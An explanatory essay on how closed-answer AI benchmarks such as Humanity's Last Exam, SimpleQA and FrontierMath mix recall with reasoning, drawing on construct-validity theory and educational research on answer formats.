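# Recall and Reasoning in Closed-Answer AI Evaluations

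## What is the difference between recall and reasoning on a closed-answer test?

A closed-answer question has one accepted short answer or a fixed set of options, so a grader can mark it without judging the working. Examples are multiple-choice questions, questions whose answer is a single number, and questions whose answer is a word or phrase that must match the key exactly. Schools have long used such questions, and AI researchers now use them to measure large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. An item is a single test question together with its answer key and scoring rule. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) defines a benchmark as a curated selection of questions and answers that gives an objective measure of a model's performance.

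Most of these benchmarks use closed answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from the proceedings of leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Exact matching, in which a program compares the model's answer with the key, contributed to the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks and was the only metric in 40.7%. Multiple choice appeared in 40.0%, and free responses of a few words in 38.5%. Only 13.0% used human ratings.

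Checking a closed answer against a key costs almost nothing, so an evaluator can run thousands of items on dozens of models. Two graders who use the same key and scoring rule give the same mark. Most benchmarks are also public, as Kearns points out, so outsiders can reproduce a result. Choosing the scoring rule still takes some judgment. In *ISOSCI*, a benchmark of science problems, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) required a matching letter for multiple choice and an identical string for short text answers, but accepted any number within 2% of the key. When they reviewed 50 chemistry responses from another benchmark by hand, they found three that the scoring program had wrongly rejected because of rounding.

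Errors of that size are a smaller problem than not knowing how a test-taker reached an answer. The grader sees only the answer, and a test-taker can reach the same one by remembering it or working it out.

### Two ends of a continuum

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models process different benchmarks, separates recall from reasoning by the amount of intermediate transformation between question and answer. This definition is more workable than the everyday one, which treats the two as opposites. Recall, which the paper calls knowledge retrieval, means producing stored facts or concepts with little or no change. Reasoning means reaching an answer by combining or transforming information through intermediate steps: inference, calculation, comparison, or keeping track of a changing situation.

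Most tasks need some recall and some reasoning, so Wang and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum and label a whole benchmark only by whichever dominates. The definition is imprecise because "amount of transformation" has no agreed unit, and a beginner may need five steps for what an expert does in one. It is still more useful than a sharp boundary because it focuses attention on what happens between the question and the answer.

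Researchers call the information stored in a language model parametric knowledge. It is whatever the model can produce from its trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without searching the web or reading a supplied document. For example, a model draws on parametric knowledge for the boiling point of ethanol if it gives the figure unaided, but not if it looks the figure up online.

### One gas problem, three routes

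An item from Abdaljalil and colleagues illustrates the continuum between recall and reasoning. The test-taker must find the pressure, in atmospheres, of two moles of an ideal gas that fill 49.2 litres at 300 kelvin.

One test-taker has seen this exact question and its answer before, and writes "1.0". The test-taker only matches the question to something stored in memory.

Another has never seen the question but remembers the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, in which P is pressure, V volume, n the number of moles, T temperature and R a constant, 0.0821 in these units. The rest is substitution:

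P = nRT / V = (2.0 × 0.0821 × 300) / 49.2 = 49.26 / 49.2 ≈ 1.00

A physicist who has forgotten the law can rebuild it from the motion of molecules. Picture N molecules, each of mass m, in a cubic box of side L. A molecule moving at speed v towards one wall bounces straight back, which changes its momentum by 2mv, and it returns to hit the same wall after a time 2L/v. Dividing one by the other gives an average force of mv²/L. Adding up the molecules and dividing by the area of the wall, L², gives the pressure:

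P = N m⟨v²⟩ / V

Here ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed along that direction. In statistical mechanics, m⟨v²⟩ = kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, so PV = NkT. Two moles contain about 1.204 × 10²⁴ molecules, and kT at 300 kelvin is about 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Their product is roughly 4,990 joules. Dividing it by the volume, 0.0492 cubic metres, gives a pressure of about 101,400 pascals, or 1.00 atmosphere.

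All three earn the same mark. Under the 2% rule the program accepts anything from 0.98 to 1.02 and records a one.

Remembering the answer is pure recall, while the physicist's derivation is much closer to reasoning. But the derivation also starts from remembered material: how momentum changes in a collision, how temperature relates to molecular energy, and the values of two constants. Substituting into a remembered law falls in between, because it combines a fact recalled whole with a short calculation. Length alone does not determine where an answer belongs. A student who has copied out the molecular derivation ten times before an exam is using recall when they reproduce it almost unchanged, even if the written answer looks like reasoning.

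A chemistry student could also answer the question without the value of R or the formula, by remembering that a mole of gas fills 22.4 litres at 273 kelvin and one atmosphere. Two moles then fill 44.8 litres, and warming them to 300 kelvin at the same pressure expands them to 44.8 × 300/273, or 49.2 litres. That is the volume in the question, so the pressure must still be one atmosphere.

The same question can test recall in one person and reasoning in another. Even for a question as simple as 14 × 4, an adult may know that the answer is 56, while one child splits it into 10 × 4 and 4 × 4 and another starts from 6 × 4 = 24 and counts up by fours. Calling something "a recall question" is therefore a claim about both the question and the people who will probably answer it. A teacher who knows what the class has covered can make that claim with some confidence. An evaluator of language models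 usually has less basis for it, because developers seldom publish all of a model's training text.

### Three meanings of "memorized"

People who object that a model "just memorized" its answers may mean quite different things, and the gas problem helps distinguish them.

The model may have seen the test item. Researchers call this contamination, which Kearns defines as a model's exposure to benchmark data during training. Exposure does not guarantee that the model can reproduce the answer, but it can inflate the score, so an evaluator can no longer treat a correct answer as evidence of how the model would do on a new question.

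The model may instead know the relevant facts, here the gas law and the value of R. Knowing them wouldn't be cheating for a student. The model can use these facts to solve gas problems with other volumes and temperatures, whereas a memorized answer of "1.0" works only for this problem.

The model may instead have learned a solution method. Abdaljalil and colleagues describe the method for the gas problem as recalling a formula, substituting the values and computing. They pair it with an acid-base problem that follows the same pattern but requires none of the same knowledge. The task is to find the pH of a weak acid with concentration C = 0.10 and dissociation constant Kₐ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The formula is pH = −log √(KₐC), which gives about 2.87. Someone who has mastered the method but never learned this formula will get the gas problem right and may get stuck on the acid problem. Someone who knows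 the formula will still fail if they mishandle the square root or the logarithm.

Only exposure to the test item is contamination. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Removing every benchmark question from the training text fixes contamination, at least in its simplest form, but leaves the model's knowledge of facts and methods unchanged. People can reasonably disagree about whether a model has seen the item if it has read the gas problem with different numbers, or a forum post that works through the same question in other words.

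Knowing facts and methods is not a flaw in itself. A chemistry teacher, for example, wants students to remember the gas law. Whether remembering it makes a test less useful depends on what the teacher wanted to measure. Educational measurement has established terms for this problem.

### Construct, validity and response process

A test's construct is the ability its makers want to measure. Nobody can observe "mathematical reasoning" directly, so test-makers choose tasks that should require it and a rule for scoring them. For GSM8K, a well-known AI benchmark, Bean and colleagues identify the construct as multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task as giving short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric as exact match. People later use the score to make claims about the construct, but the program that marks the test checks only the final answers. Where researchers disagree about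 what a construct includes, Bean and colleagues suggest stating what it excludes, such as specifying that repeating memorized answers is not reasoning.

The American professional standards for testing define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Michael Kane and Robert Mislevy quote this definition in Ercikan and Pellegrino's 2017 collection, *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments*. A test is therefore never valid or invalid in itself. The same correct answer to the gas problem is decent evidence that a student has learned some school chemistry but poor evidence that the student can derive a law from first principles.

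The response process is what a test-taker does between reading an item and answering it. Ercikan and Pellegrino include the thoughts, strategies and behavior people use to read a task, interpret it and formulate a solution. Researchers study it by asking people to think aloud, tracking their eye movements, or timing them and logging their clicks. Such evidence is most needed when a test is meant to measure something beyond memory. According to *Evidence based on Response Processes*, a slide from NAGB, the board that oversees the United States' national school assessment, the makers of a test of higher-level thinking would have to show that people are "not just recalling something from memory" when they answer.

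Kane and Mislevy describe how a score can mislead even when every answer is marked correctly. A pupil may answer a question on a reading test from prior knowledge, without understanding the passage, so the score reflects a different process from the one the test-makers assumed. Different groups of test-takers may also reach their answers by different processes, and then equal scores do not support the same interpretation for each group. This matters when comparing people with language models, or two models that learned from different text.

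They also distinguish two kinds of claim that a score might support. A trait claim concerns a broad ability, such as quantitative reasoning, which people define largely by the kinds of task that require it. A process claim is narrower and concerns the steps by which someone solves a particular kind of problem. People easily confuse the two when they discuss AI "reasoning". A high score on a mathematics benchmark may support the modest trait claim that a model usually gets problems of this kind right, but it does not necessarily support the process claim that the model worked the answers out.

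Ercikan and Pellegrino note that test-makers rarely use response-process data, which show how test-takers reach their answers, to check what scores mean, although the professional standards call for it. Of the AI benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, but for a given benchmark this could be as little as a suggestion by its creators that their design better captured what users intend.

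### What a score leaves open

Language models can still produce results that were not in their training data. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July, Terence Tao's post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on the blog What's new explained how an explicit formula found with the AI model Fable refutes the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing conjecture in algebra, in three or more dimensions.

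Recall played a part even in the unit-distance proof, although no model could have recalled the answer. Experts told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the proof's mathematical tools were not new, but that their application to this problem appeared to be.

The Jacobian counterexample also resembles a closed answer, since it is a short formula that anyone can check with a brief calculation. A short, checkable answer can therefore come from high-level reasoning. Recall cannot explain this result, because there was no solution to remember. A benchmark item usually lacks that guarantee, because its author normally has to know the answer to write the key.

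What a model can recall and what it can work out can differ widely. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, the family of models to which Fable belongs, what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample, a couple of days after it was discovered. Claude answered that nobody had found one and that the conjecture remained open, as one would expect from parametric knowledge that predates the discovery. Claude would have gotten a closed-answer question about the conjecture's status wrong that week, even though a Claude model had just helped to settle it.

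The issue, then, is what someone may conclude from a closed-answer score. A model's chance of answering an item correctly is a sum over the routes it might take:

P(correct) = Σ P(route) × P(correct given that route)

The score estimates only the left-hand side, and very different mixtures on the right can give the same total. Suppose three models each score about 60 on a test of 100 four-option questions. The first has stored the answers to 60 questions and fails the rest. The second has stored none and works out 60. The third can solve 47 and guesses blindly at the other 53, which should add about 13 correct answers. On 100 fresh questions of the same kind, the first model can only guess, while the other two should score about the same as before. Kearns observes that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it performs on any one benchmark, and they can't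 determine that from the score of 60 alone.

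## Do short, exactly checkable answers lead question writers toward retrieval?

Whether a benchmark tests mostly recall or mostly reasoning depends on who writes its questions and under what rules. If the rules make recall questions easier to write than reasoning questions, recall questions may make up much of a test even if nobody intended that. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), one of the best-known closed-answer benchmarks, is useful for studying this effect because its organizers have published their rules, their review process and some of the questions.

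HLE has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, contributed by nearly 1,000 specialists. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, organized it because leading models were already scoring above 90% on older tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Together with the HLE Contributors Consortium, the two organizations described the benchmark in a 2026 *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Scale Labs' public page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists both depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge among its aims, so questions about facts have a legitimate place in it, but they make it a mistake to read the single score as a measure of reasoning.

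### How a question got into HLE

Contributors to the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark submitted each question with a detailed solution and an answer, which had to be short and easy to verify. About 24% of the final questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require an exact answer such as a number or a phrase. The organizers prohibited open-ended questions and subjective interpretations. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that introduced the benchmark, reproduces the instructions to reviewers, under which a question of the form "Give a proof of..." scored zero.

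The rules on content are harder to reconcile. Questions had to be original and non-searchable, "ensuring models cannot rely on memorization or simple retrieval methods", according to the Nature paper. The same paragraph of the paper allows questions to test knowledge of highly specific topics, such as "precise historical details, trivia and local customs". The reviewers' instructions also accepted trivia if it was hard enough.

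The originality requirement and the ban on searchable questions make sense together only if "retrieval" means looking something up. Originality guards against contamination, since a question that nobody had yet written cannot be in a model's training data, and the ban guards against a quick look-up. Neither rule prevents a model from answering out of parametric knowledge, because a newly written question can still be trivia.

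The organizers tested each question on the strongest models then available before any person reviewed it. Text-only questions went to six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-answer question passed only if every model failed it, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed and went on to expert review. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped the contributors refine these, which left about 6,000 candidates. From those, the organizers and expert reviewers approved a public set, which now has 2,500 questions, and a private set, which they keep back to detect models that have memorized the public answers.

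Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes. Half the money went to the 50 best questions, at $5,000 each, and the other half went to the next 500, at $500 each. At least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions earned no prize. Their writers were offered co-authorship on the paper, regardless of how long a question took to write.

When a model takes the exam, it writes an explanation, an answer and its confidence in that answer. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the key, under instructions not to attempt the problem itself. The explanation gives evaluators some written working for every question, but it does not affect the mark.

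### Why an obscure fact is a cheap question

These rules give contributors a reason to prefer recall questions, though they don't require such questions. A contributor needs a question that the strongest models get wrong and that has one undisputed short answer. A hard derivation can meet both conditions, but the contributor must invent a problem, solve it, make sure no other answer is defensible, and hope the models find no shortcut.

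Writing a question about an obscure fact takes less work than writing one that requires reasoning. Models often lack the fact because few texts mention it, and if it is a count, a date or a name, the answer is already short. A specialist may know dozens of such facts. The ban on searchable questions excludes facts on the first page of search results, but still allows those in an old monograph or those the specialist learned in the laboratory.

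The argument can be put as a comparison of costs. If drafting a question takes t hours and the organizers accept it with probability p, a contributor spends on average t/p hours for each accepted question. Facts are the cheaper choice whenever

t(fact) / p(fact) < t(derivation) / p(derivation)

The 2,500 public questions are about 3.6% of the 70,000 logged attempts. Suppose a fact question takes half an hour to draft and is accepted at that average rate. A writer would then spend an average of 14 hours drafting for each accepted question. If a derivation takes six hours to draft, it takes less time per accepted question only when its chance of acceptance exceeds 43%. The drafting times are invented, and so is the assumption that both kinds of question take the same time to submit. Still, if derivations take much longer to draft, they would need a much higher acceptance rate to make up for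 it.

Review probably did little to offset this. Phan and colleagues explain that reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. A cited fact is easier to check in five minutes than a page of algebra. The prizes worked in the other direction, at least for ambitious contributors. The Center for AI Safety's public call for questions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, offered awards for quality or novelty, discouraged trick questions and strongly encouraged contributors to have doctoral-level training or at least five years in a technical job. Someone hoping for $5,000 had good reason to submit an elegant problem, more so than someone hoping only for co-authorship.

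The work needed to write a reasoning question also varies by contributor. A mathematician who has just finished a long calculation for a research paper can turn the result into a question in minutes. An anatomist or a historian seldom has a derivation that ends in a number. The tendency to ask for facts is therefore likely to be weak in mathematics and strong in descriptive subjects, where most of what an expert knows that others don't is factual.

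### Two sample questions

Two of the questions printed in the Nature paper differ greatly in what they require. The ecology question is about a small oval bone in the tail of hummingbirds. The bone is a sesamoid, meaning that it is embedded in a tendon or a similar sheet of tissue. The question describes the bone's location in technical detail and asks for a single number, the number of paired tendons it supports.

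A reader can't calculate that number from the wording of the question. Someone who has read the right anatomical description, or dissected the right bird, can answer immediately. An expert on bird muscles might work it out from knowing which tendons pass nearby, but most test-takers would have to recall it or guess. A blind guess has a fair chance of being right, because few anatomical counts of this kind are large.

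The computer science example describes a random process on a graph, a set of points called vertices, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. Two tokens, 0 and 1, sit on neighboring vertices. At each step a fair coin flip selects one token, which moves to a random neighbor of the other token's vertex, possibly the one it already occupies. The test-taker must decide which of five classes of graph guarantees that the process settles into a single long-run distribution in which every placement of the tokens is equally likely.

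A solver can begin by comparing each move with its reverse. Suppose token 1 is at vertex v, which has d neighbors, and token 0 moves from u to w. The probability of that move is

½ × 1/d

The probability of moving back from w to u is the same, because v still has d neighbors. When every move is as likely as its reverse, the uniform distribution doesn't change from step to step. This holds on any finite graph, so the only remaining issue is whether the tokens can get from every placement to every other.

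The tokens can't reach every placement if the graph is disconnected or bipartite, meaning its vertices fall into two sides with edges only between the sides. On a bipartite graph, token 0 always moves to a neighbor of token 1, which keeps it on its original side. A connected graph that is not bipartite contains a cycle of odd length. The tokens can leapfrog along the edges to any part of the graph, and one trip around the odd cycle exchanges their positions. On a triangle, for example, they can go from (1, 2) to (3, 2), then (3, 1), then (2, 1). The tokens can therefore reach every placement, and since a token may stay put, the process can't be periodic. The answer is option D, all connected non-bipartite graphs. Each of the other options includes a graph that is disconnected or bipartite.

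The answer to this problem is one letter, shorter than many factual answers. The question defines its own process, so a test-taker who knows basic graph theory has everything needed to solve it. They must still recall some facts, such as the link between bipartite graphs and odd cycles, and a random guess has a one-in-five chance of being correct. But solving the problem requires combining several steps that the question does not supply.

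A chemistry example from the same paper lies between the two. When heated, a molecule undergoes two ring-closing reactions and then a cycloaddition to form endiandric acid B methyl ester, and the test-taker must name the type of each step. A chemist can count the electrons involved and apply a standard rule: with heat, eight electrons close a ring by one kind of rotation (conrotatory) and six by the other (disrotatory). But this cascade is famous in organic chemistry, so a well-read chemist could recall the whole sequence.

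### Long derivations with short answers

The graph question, like the Jacobian counterexample, is good evidence that short answers don't require shallow questions. Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, or roughly 1,025 questions, and HLE's organizers say they emphasized problems that test deep reasoning. Mathematics, physics, computer science and engineering together make up 64%.

However, a question's subject is only a rough guide to how much reasoning it requires. "How many groups of order 512 are there?" is an algebra question, and the answer is 10,494,213. Mathematicians established the number with a large computation, but almost anyone who gives it today is recalling it.

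FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, relies more than HLE on the principle that hard work can end in a short answer. Glazer and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024, asked professional mathematicians for original problems that could take a specialist hours or days. Each problem needed an answer that a program can verify, such as a number or another definite mathematical object. Someone who had not done the mathematics also had to have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer, a standard the hummingbird question would not meet. Large or complicated answers make guessing harder.

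An answer that is hard to guess can still be recalled, as the eight-digit answer about groups shows. FrontierMath deals with recall mainly by requiring new problems. Even when a problem is new, a correct number does not show that the solver could prove it. For example, a question might ask how many ways dominoes can cover a 2 × 10 board. The last part of the board holds either one upright domino or two flat ones, so the number of coverings for length n is the sum of those for lengths n − 1 and n − 2. Starting from 1 and 2, this gives 89 for length 10. A solver could also reach 89 by counting the first few cases by hand, getting 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and recognizing the Fibonacci numbers. That takes some reasoning, but it does not show why the pattern continues, as a proof must.

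One result in the Nature paper suggests that working through a question helps on HLE. When the organizers grouped responses by length, the accuracy of several reasoning models rose steadily with length up to about 16,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models write), then fell. Long working would probably help less if HLE tested only facts that a model either had or lacked. But the result doesn't compare short and long attempts at the same question, so the kinds of question that draw long responses could explain part of the pattern.

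### Removing what a search can find

After the first release, the organizers tried to remove questions that a web search could answer. They tested versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar, and flagged a question as potentially searchable if a model answered it correctly with a search tool but incorrectly without one. They then examined each flagged question by hand and removed those that were easy to find on the web. According to Scale Labs, removing these questions and correcting errors reduced the public set from 2,700 questions to 2,500 in April 2025, with some replacements from a backup pool.

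The procedure catches easy look-ups but does much less about recall of obscure facts. If the tendon count in the hummingbird question were in an encyclopedia article, a search model would find it and the organizers could remove the question. If the count appeared only in a scanned monograph that search engines index badly, the search model would miss it and nobody would flag the question. But another model might have been trained on the monograph, and it could then answer from memory, with no more reasoning than if the count were in an encyclopedia.

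Flagging can also pick out reasoning questions. A search may supply a theorem that the model lacked, but the model must still complete several steps to reach the answer. A right answer with search doesn't show that the answer itself was on a web page, so the manual audit was necessary.

The organizers report that models scored about the same before and after the removal. This is weak evidence about the mix of recall and reasoning questions. Models had missed all the flagged questions without search, so removing them could hardly change a low score. For example, a model with 216 correct answers out of 2,700 scores 8%. Removing 200 questions it had missed would raise its score only to 8.6%, even if all 200 had been pure recall.

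Among factual questions, the removal also favors those with the least accessible evidence. The organizers deliberately included some of these, such as questions based on contributors' own experiments, to test knowledge "beyond what is readily indexed on the internet". They acknowledge that outside reviewers often find such answers hard to verify.

### Wrong answer keys and later versions

When answers are hard to verify, errors get into the key. Before the release, the organizers recruited students from leading American universities to fully solve samples of questions in two rounds. The Nature paper gives the sample size as 200 per round, while Phan and colleagues had given 300. After discussions with the question writers and further corrections, the organizers estimated that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the public set.

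In 2025, Skarlinski and colleagues at FutureHouse, a research organization that develops AI for science, published an audit titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. The exam's organizers responded with a targeted review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found disagreement on about 18%. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every question to which a single reviewer objected. They argue that several reviewers are necessary because one may know of a decades-old paper that the others have missed. This is a fair defense of the lower figure, but it also shows how much answering some questions correctly depends on having read a particular document.

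Testing questions on frontier models raised the share with wrong answer keys, because a model that gave the true answer to such a question counted as having failed, and the question went through. If, for illustration, 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and nearly all of those passed, they would make up about 2,100 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 16%. Reviewers presumably caught some of these errors. Questions about obscure facts are especially vulnerable, because few people can notice a mistake in the key. Questions that need long derivations are also at risk, because reviewers were not required to check them.

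Eight leading models averaged 7 to 10 percentage points higher on *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the benchmark, than on the original. They gained 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer key was wrong. Some of HLE's difficulty therefore came from these errors rather than from hard recall or reasoning, because models lost marks when they didn't reproduce an author's mistake.

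The organizers have since produced their own revision of the exam, HLE-Rolling, a separate version that they update with community feedback. For the September 17, 2026 release, they corrected questions with help from outside experts and replaced some easy ones with harder ones from the held-out set. Scale Labs presents it as the version to move to once errors in the original answer key prevent models from making further progress. These changes make the test cleaner and harder, but a question can be harder either because it requires a longer derivation or because it depends on a more obscure fact.

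HLE-Diamond deals with the mixture more directly. Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, describes it in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* methodology as 1,000 open-answer questions, 500 testing reasoning and 500 testing knowledge. An evaluator could therefore report a separate score for each. But its designers chose the equal split, so it can't be used to estimate the proportions in the original 2,500 questions. The Nature paper breaks those questions down by subject and format, but doesn't count them by cognitive demand. The 41% for mathematics is the nearest substitute, but a poor one for the reasons above.

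### A test built for recall

SimpleQA uses the same answer format to test recall deliberately. Wei and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2024, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Each of its 4,326 short factual questions had to have a single indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time, and the question writer had to support that answer with a web source. A second person answered each question independently, and the team kept it only if the two answers agreed. The team also selected questions that GPT-4 models tended to get wrong.

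Haas and colleagues at Google revised SimpleQA in 2025 as SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions, by removing duplicates, balancing the topics and resolving conflicts between sources. They state in the paper's subtitle that the benchmark is meant to measure parametric knowledge, so a model that recalls the right date has shown the ability being tested.

SimpleQA and HLE both have short answers and automatic grading, and both use questions selected by testing them against models. HLE's organizers also took their method of measuring a model's confidence from SimpleQA. But the two have nearly opposite rules on evidence. A SimpleQA writer had to show where on the web the answer could be found, while an HLE contributor had to avoid answers that were easy to find there. Neither rule makes a question take more steps to answer. A question about an obscure fact in a poorly indexed book suits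 HLE but not SimpleQA, because the answer is too hard to look up, yet a test-taker would still answer it by recall.

FrontierMath and SimpleQA show that questions with short answers can test either reasoning or recall, since the answer can be the result of several days' mathematics or a date from a biography. Which of these the format encourages depends on the surrounding rules. HLE rewarded questions that defeated models, accepted trivia and set no minimum number of steps, which made obscure facts attractive to many contributors. Finding out how many contributors chose them would require rating the questions one by one. Organizers who want reasoning could weaken the incentive and keep automatic grading, for instance by requiring each question to state the specialized facts needed to solve it. Under that rule, the hummingbird question would have to state its own answer, while the graph question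 would barely change.

The format does exclude some kinds of work. A test that gives marks only for matching a key can't credit an original proof, a well-designed experiment or a persuasive interpretation of a text, because each can be good in many different ways. It also excludes most unsolved problems, and HLE requires a known solution for every question. Its organizers acknowledge that a high score would show expert performance on closed academic questions but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research autonomously.

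## Does the answer format change which skill a question measures?

Schools had to choose between cheap marking and a wider range of tasks long before AI developers did. In the United States, pressure to hold schools accountable favored multiple-choice tests, which cost little to mark. In *The Real Test Bias*, a report for the Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE, Frederiksen (1981) wrote that these tests had almost entirely replaced tests with written answers. He argued that schools therefore neglect what the tests don't measure. He published an article with the same title in *American Psychologist* in 1984.

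Earlier studies persuaded Frederiksen that answer format makes little difference on tests of basic skills but matters on complex tasks that involve problem solving. His view was more specific than the common complaint that multiple-choice questions test only memory. He also thought that conventional tests favor the teaching of crystallized intelligence, which rests on acquired knowledge, over fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems.

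A test's format can affect teaching and measurement differently. If pupils who write well also do well on a grammar quiz, ranking pupils by their quiz scores may correctly order them by writing ability this year. The ranking may no longer be correct once schools drill pupils for the quiz.

### One test of scientific thinking in two forms

Frederiksen had already helped test whether format matters on a complex task. In *Construct Validity of Free-Response and Machine Scorable Versions of a Test*, Carlson, Frederiksen and Ward (1978) studied 172 final-year psychology students who hoped to go to graduate school. The students took a test called Formulating Hypotheses, which asks for possible explanations of a research finding. Each student wrote hypotheses for six items, then chose from supplied hypotheses on eight machine-scorable items. The team also published the work as a journal article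 in 1980.

The researchers scored the quality of the hypotheses, their number, and how many were unusual. Quality scores from both forms correlated substantially with reasoning, cognitive flexibility and knowledge of psychology, as GRE scores did. But the number of hypotheses was related to divergent production, the ability to come up with many different ideas, only when students wrote their own. The researchers concluded that the two forms were not parallel, and that the machine-scorable one would add little information beyond GRE scores.

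A student can't show how many explanations they would have thought of when the explanations are already on the page. The sample was small and specialized, and everyone took the written form first, so practice or tiredness may account for some of the difference. Still, supplying the explanations removed one skill from the measurement and left several others in place.

### Two questions with the same stem

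An item's stem is its question text without any answer options. Two items are stem-equivalent when they share a stem and differ only in answer format. The gas problem from the first section becomes a stem-equivalent pair if one class writes the pressure and another chooses among 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 atmospheres.

If two formats are tested with different question stems, any difference in results may come from the questions rather than the format. Students would probably rank differently on a written exam about deriving gas laws than on a multiple-choice exam about the names of gases, but nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the format.

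*On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (Traub and Fisher, 1977) avoided this problem by testing 199 eighth-graders with the same mathematical and verbal items in three formats. According to *An Investigation of Item Type in a Standards-Based Assessment* (Hollingworth, Beard and Proctor, 2007), the study found little evidence of a format effect in mathematics and weak evidence of one in the verbal tests. *A Comparison of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Forms of Verbal Aptitude Tests* (Ward, 1982) found that format did not change the pattern of correlations for sentence completion or antonyms. Both results fit Frederiksen's view of basic skills.

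Michael Rodriguez combined many such comparisons in a 2003 synthesis. *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place* (Hift, 2014), a review of written exams in medicine, reports the main figures. Scores in the two formats had an average correlation of 0.92 across 21 comparisons with the same stems and 0.85 across 35 with different stems. A correlation of 1 would mean that a person's score in one format exactly predicted their score in the other.

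Rodriguez corrected these figures for measurement error. Any test ranks people somewhat inconsistently from one sitting to the next, and that noise lowers its correlation with every other test. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by a term for the two tests' reliabilities, which express how consistent each test is on a scale from 0 to 1:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

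With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, an observed correlation of 0.67 becomes about 0.90. Rodriguez's average before correction was 0.67, and *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results* (Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner, 2023) found the same uncorrected average in 34 studies. The corrected figure is the better guide to whether two formats measure the same ability, while the uncorrected one shows how well an actual score in one format predicts a score in the other.

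The kind of written answer matters more than these averages show. In the analysis by Breuer and colleagues, multiple-choice scores had a correlation of 0.80 with scores on short written answers, but only 0.46 with essay scores. Most AI benchmarks that don't offer options ask for a number or a phrase, so they resemble the short-answer tests.

Hollingworth and colleagues quote Rodriguez's answer to whether the two formats measure the same cognitive behavior: "They do if we write them to do so." They also cite a 1999 review by Michael Martinez for the view that different types of question may draw on different levels of thinking. The two positions are compatible, because an essay question can ask for a remembered list and a multiple-choice question can require a long calculation, even if question writers more often use essays to test reasoning and multiple choice to test recall.

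### What a high correlation leaves out

A correlation compares how people rank, so it can be high even when they reach their answers differently. Take a test of 20 questions, and suppose a student can answer K of them unaided. On the written form the student scores K. On a five-option form the same student also guesses at the rest and gets about a fifth of them right:

expected score = K + (20 − K)/5 = 4 + 0.8K

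On a 20-question test with five options per question, students who know 5, 10 and 15 answers and guess the rest can expect 8, 12 and 16 marks. On a written version, they would score about 5, 10 and 15. Apart from luck, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but three of the weakest student's eight expected marks come from guessing, which rarely earns marks on the written version.

A correlation also doesn't measure differences in average score. Across 81 studies, Breuer and colleagues found that people scored about 0.65 standard deviations higher on closed formats than on open ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the average closed-format score would fall at about the 74th percentile of open-format scores. They also found signs of publication bias, so the true gap may be smaller. The gap was not smaller on tests whose formats correlated more strongly.

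Statistical tests for a second ability have a similar weakness. Bennett, Rock and Wang (1991), in *Equivalence of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, found that a single factor gave the most parsimonious account of scores in both formats on an American computer science exam. They considered overlap in the processes the items assess to be only one possible explanation for this result. Hollingworth and colleagues found no sign of a second dimension in reading and mathematics tests taken by 3,918 Ohio pupils. But each test had only about 20 items, and the researchers acknowledge that their method had too little power to separate two closely related abilities on a test that short.

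Bennett, Berger and colleagues (1996), in *Differences in Strategies Used to Solve Stem-Equivalent ... SAT-Mathematics Items*, watched people solve word problems in both formats and found differences that total scores did not show. Format changed the difficulty of individual items more than the difficulty of the whole test. The effect was largest on items whose options left out the wrong answers people first produced. Someone who got 36 and didn't see it among the options knew to try again, and someone with only a rough estimate could pick the nearest option.

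In the gas problem, the skill measured depends on how far apart the options are. A student who remembers that two moles of gas fill about 45 litres at 273 kelvin and one atmosphere can choose 1 from the widely spaced list above without calculating. If the options were 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10, that estimate would be too rough to choose between them.

The same SAT study also found that people often used similar methods in both formats. Even without options, some guessed a plausible answer and checked it against the question. The study concluded that the two formats would generally give comparable measurements for problems of this kind.

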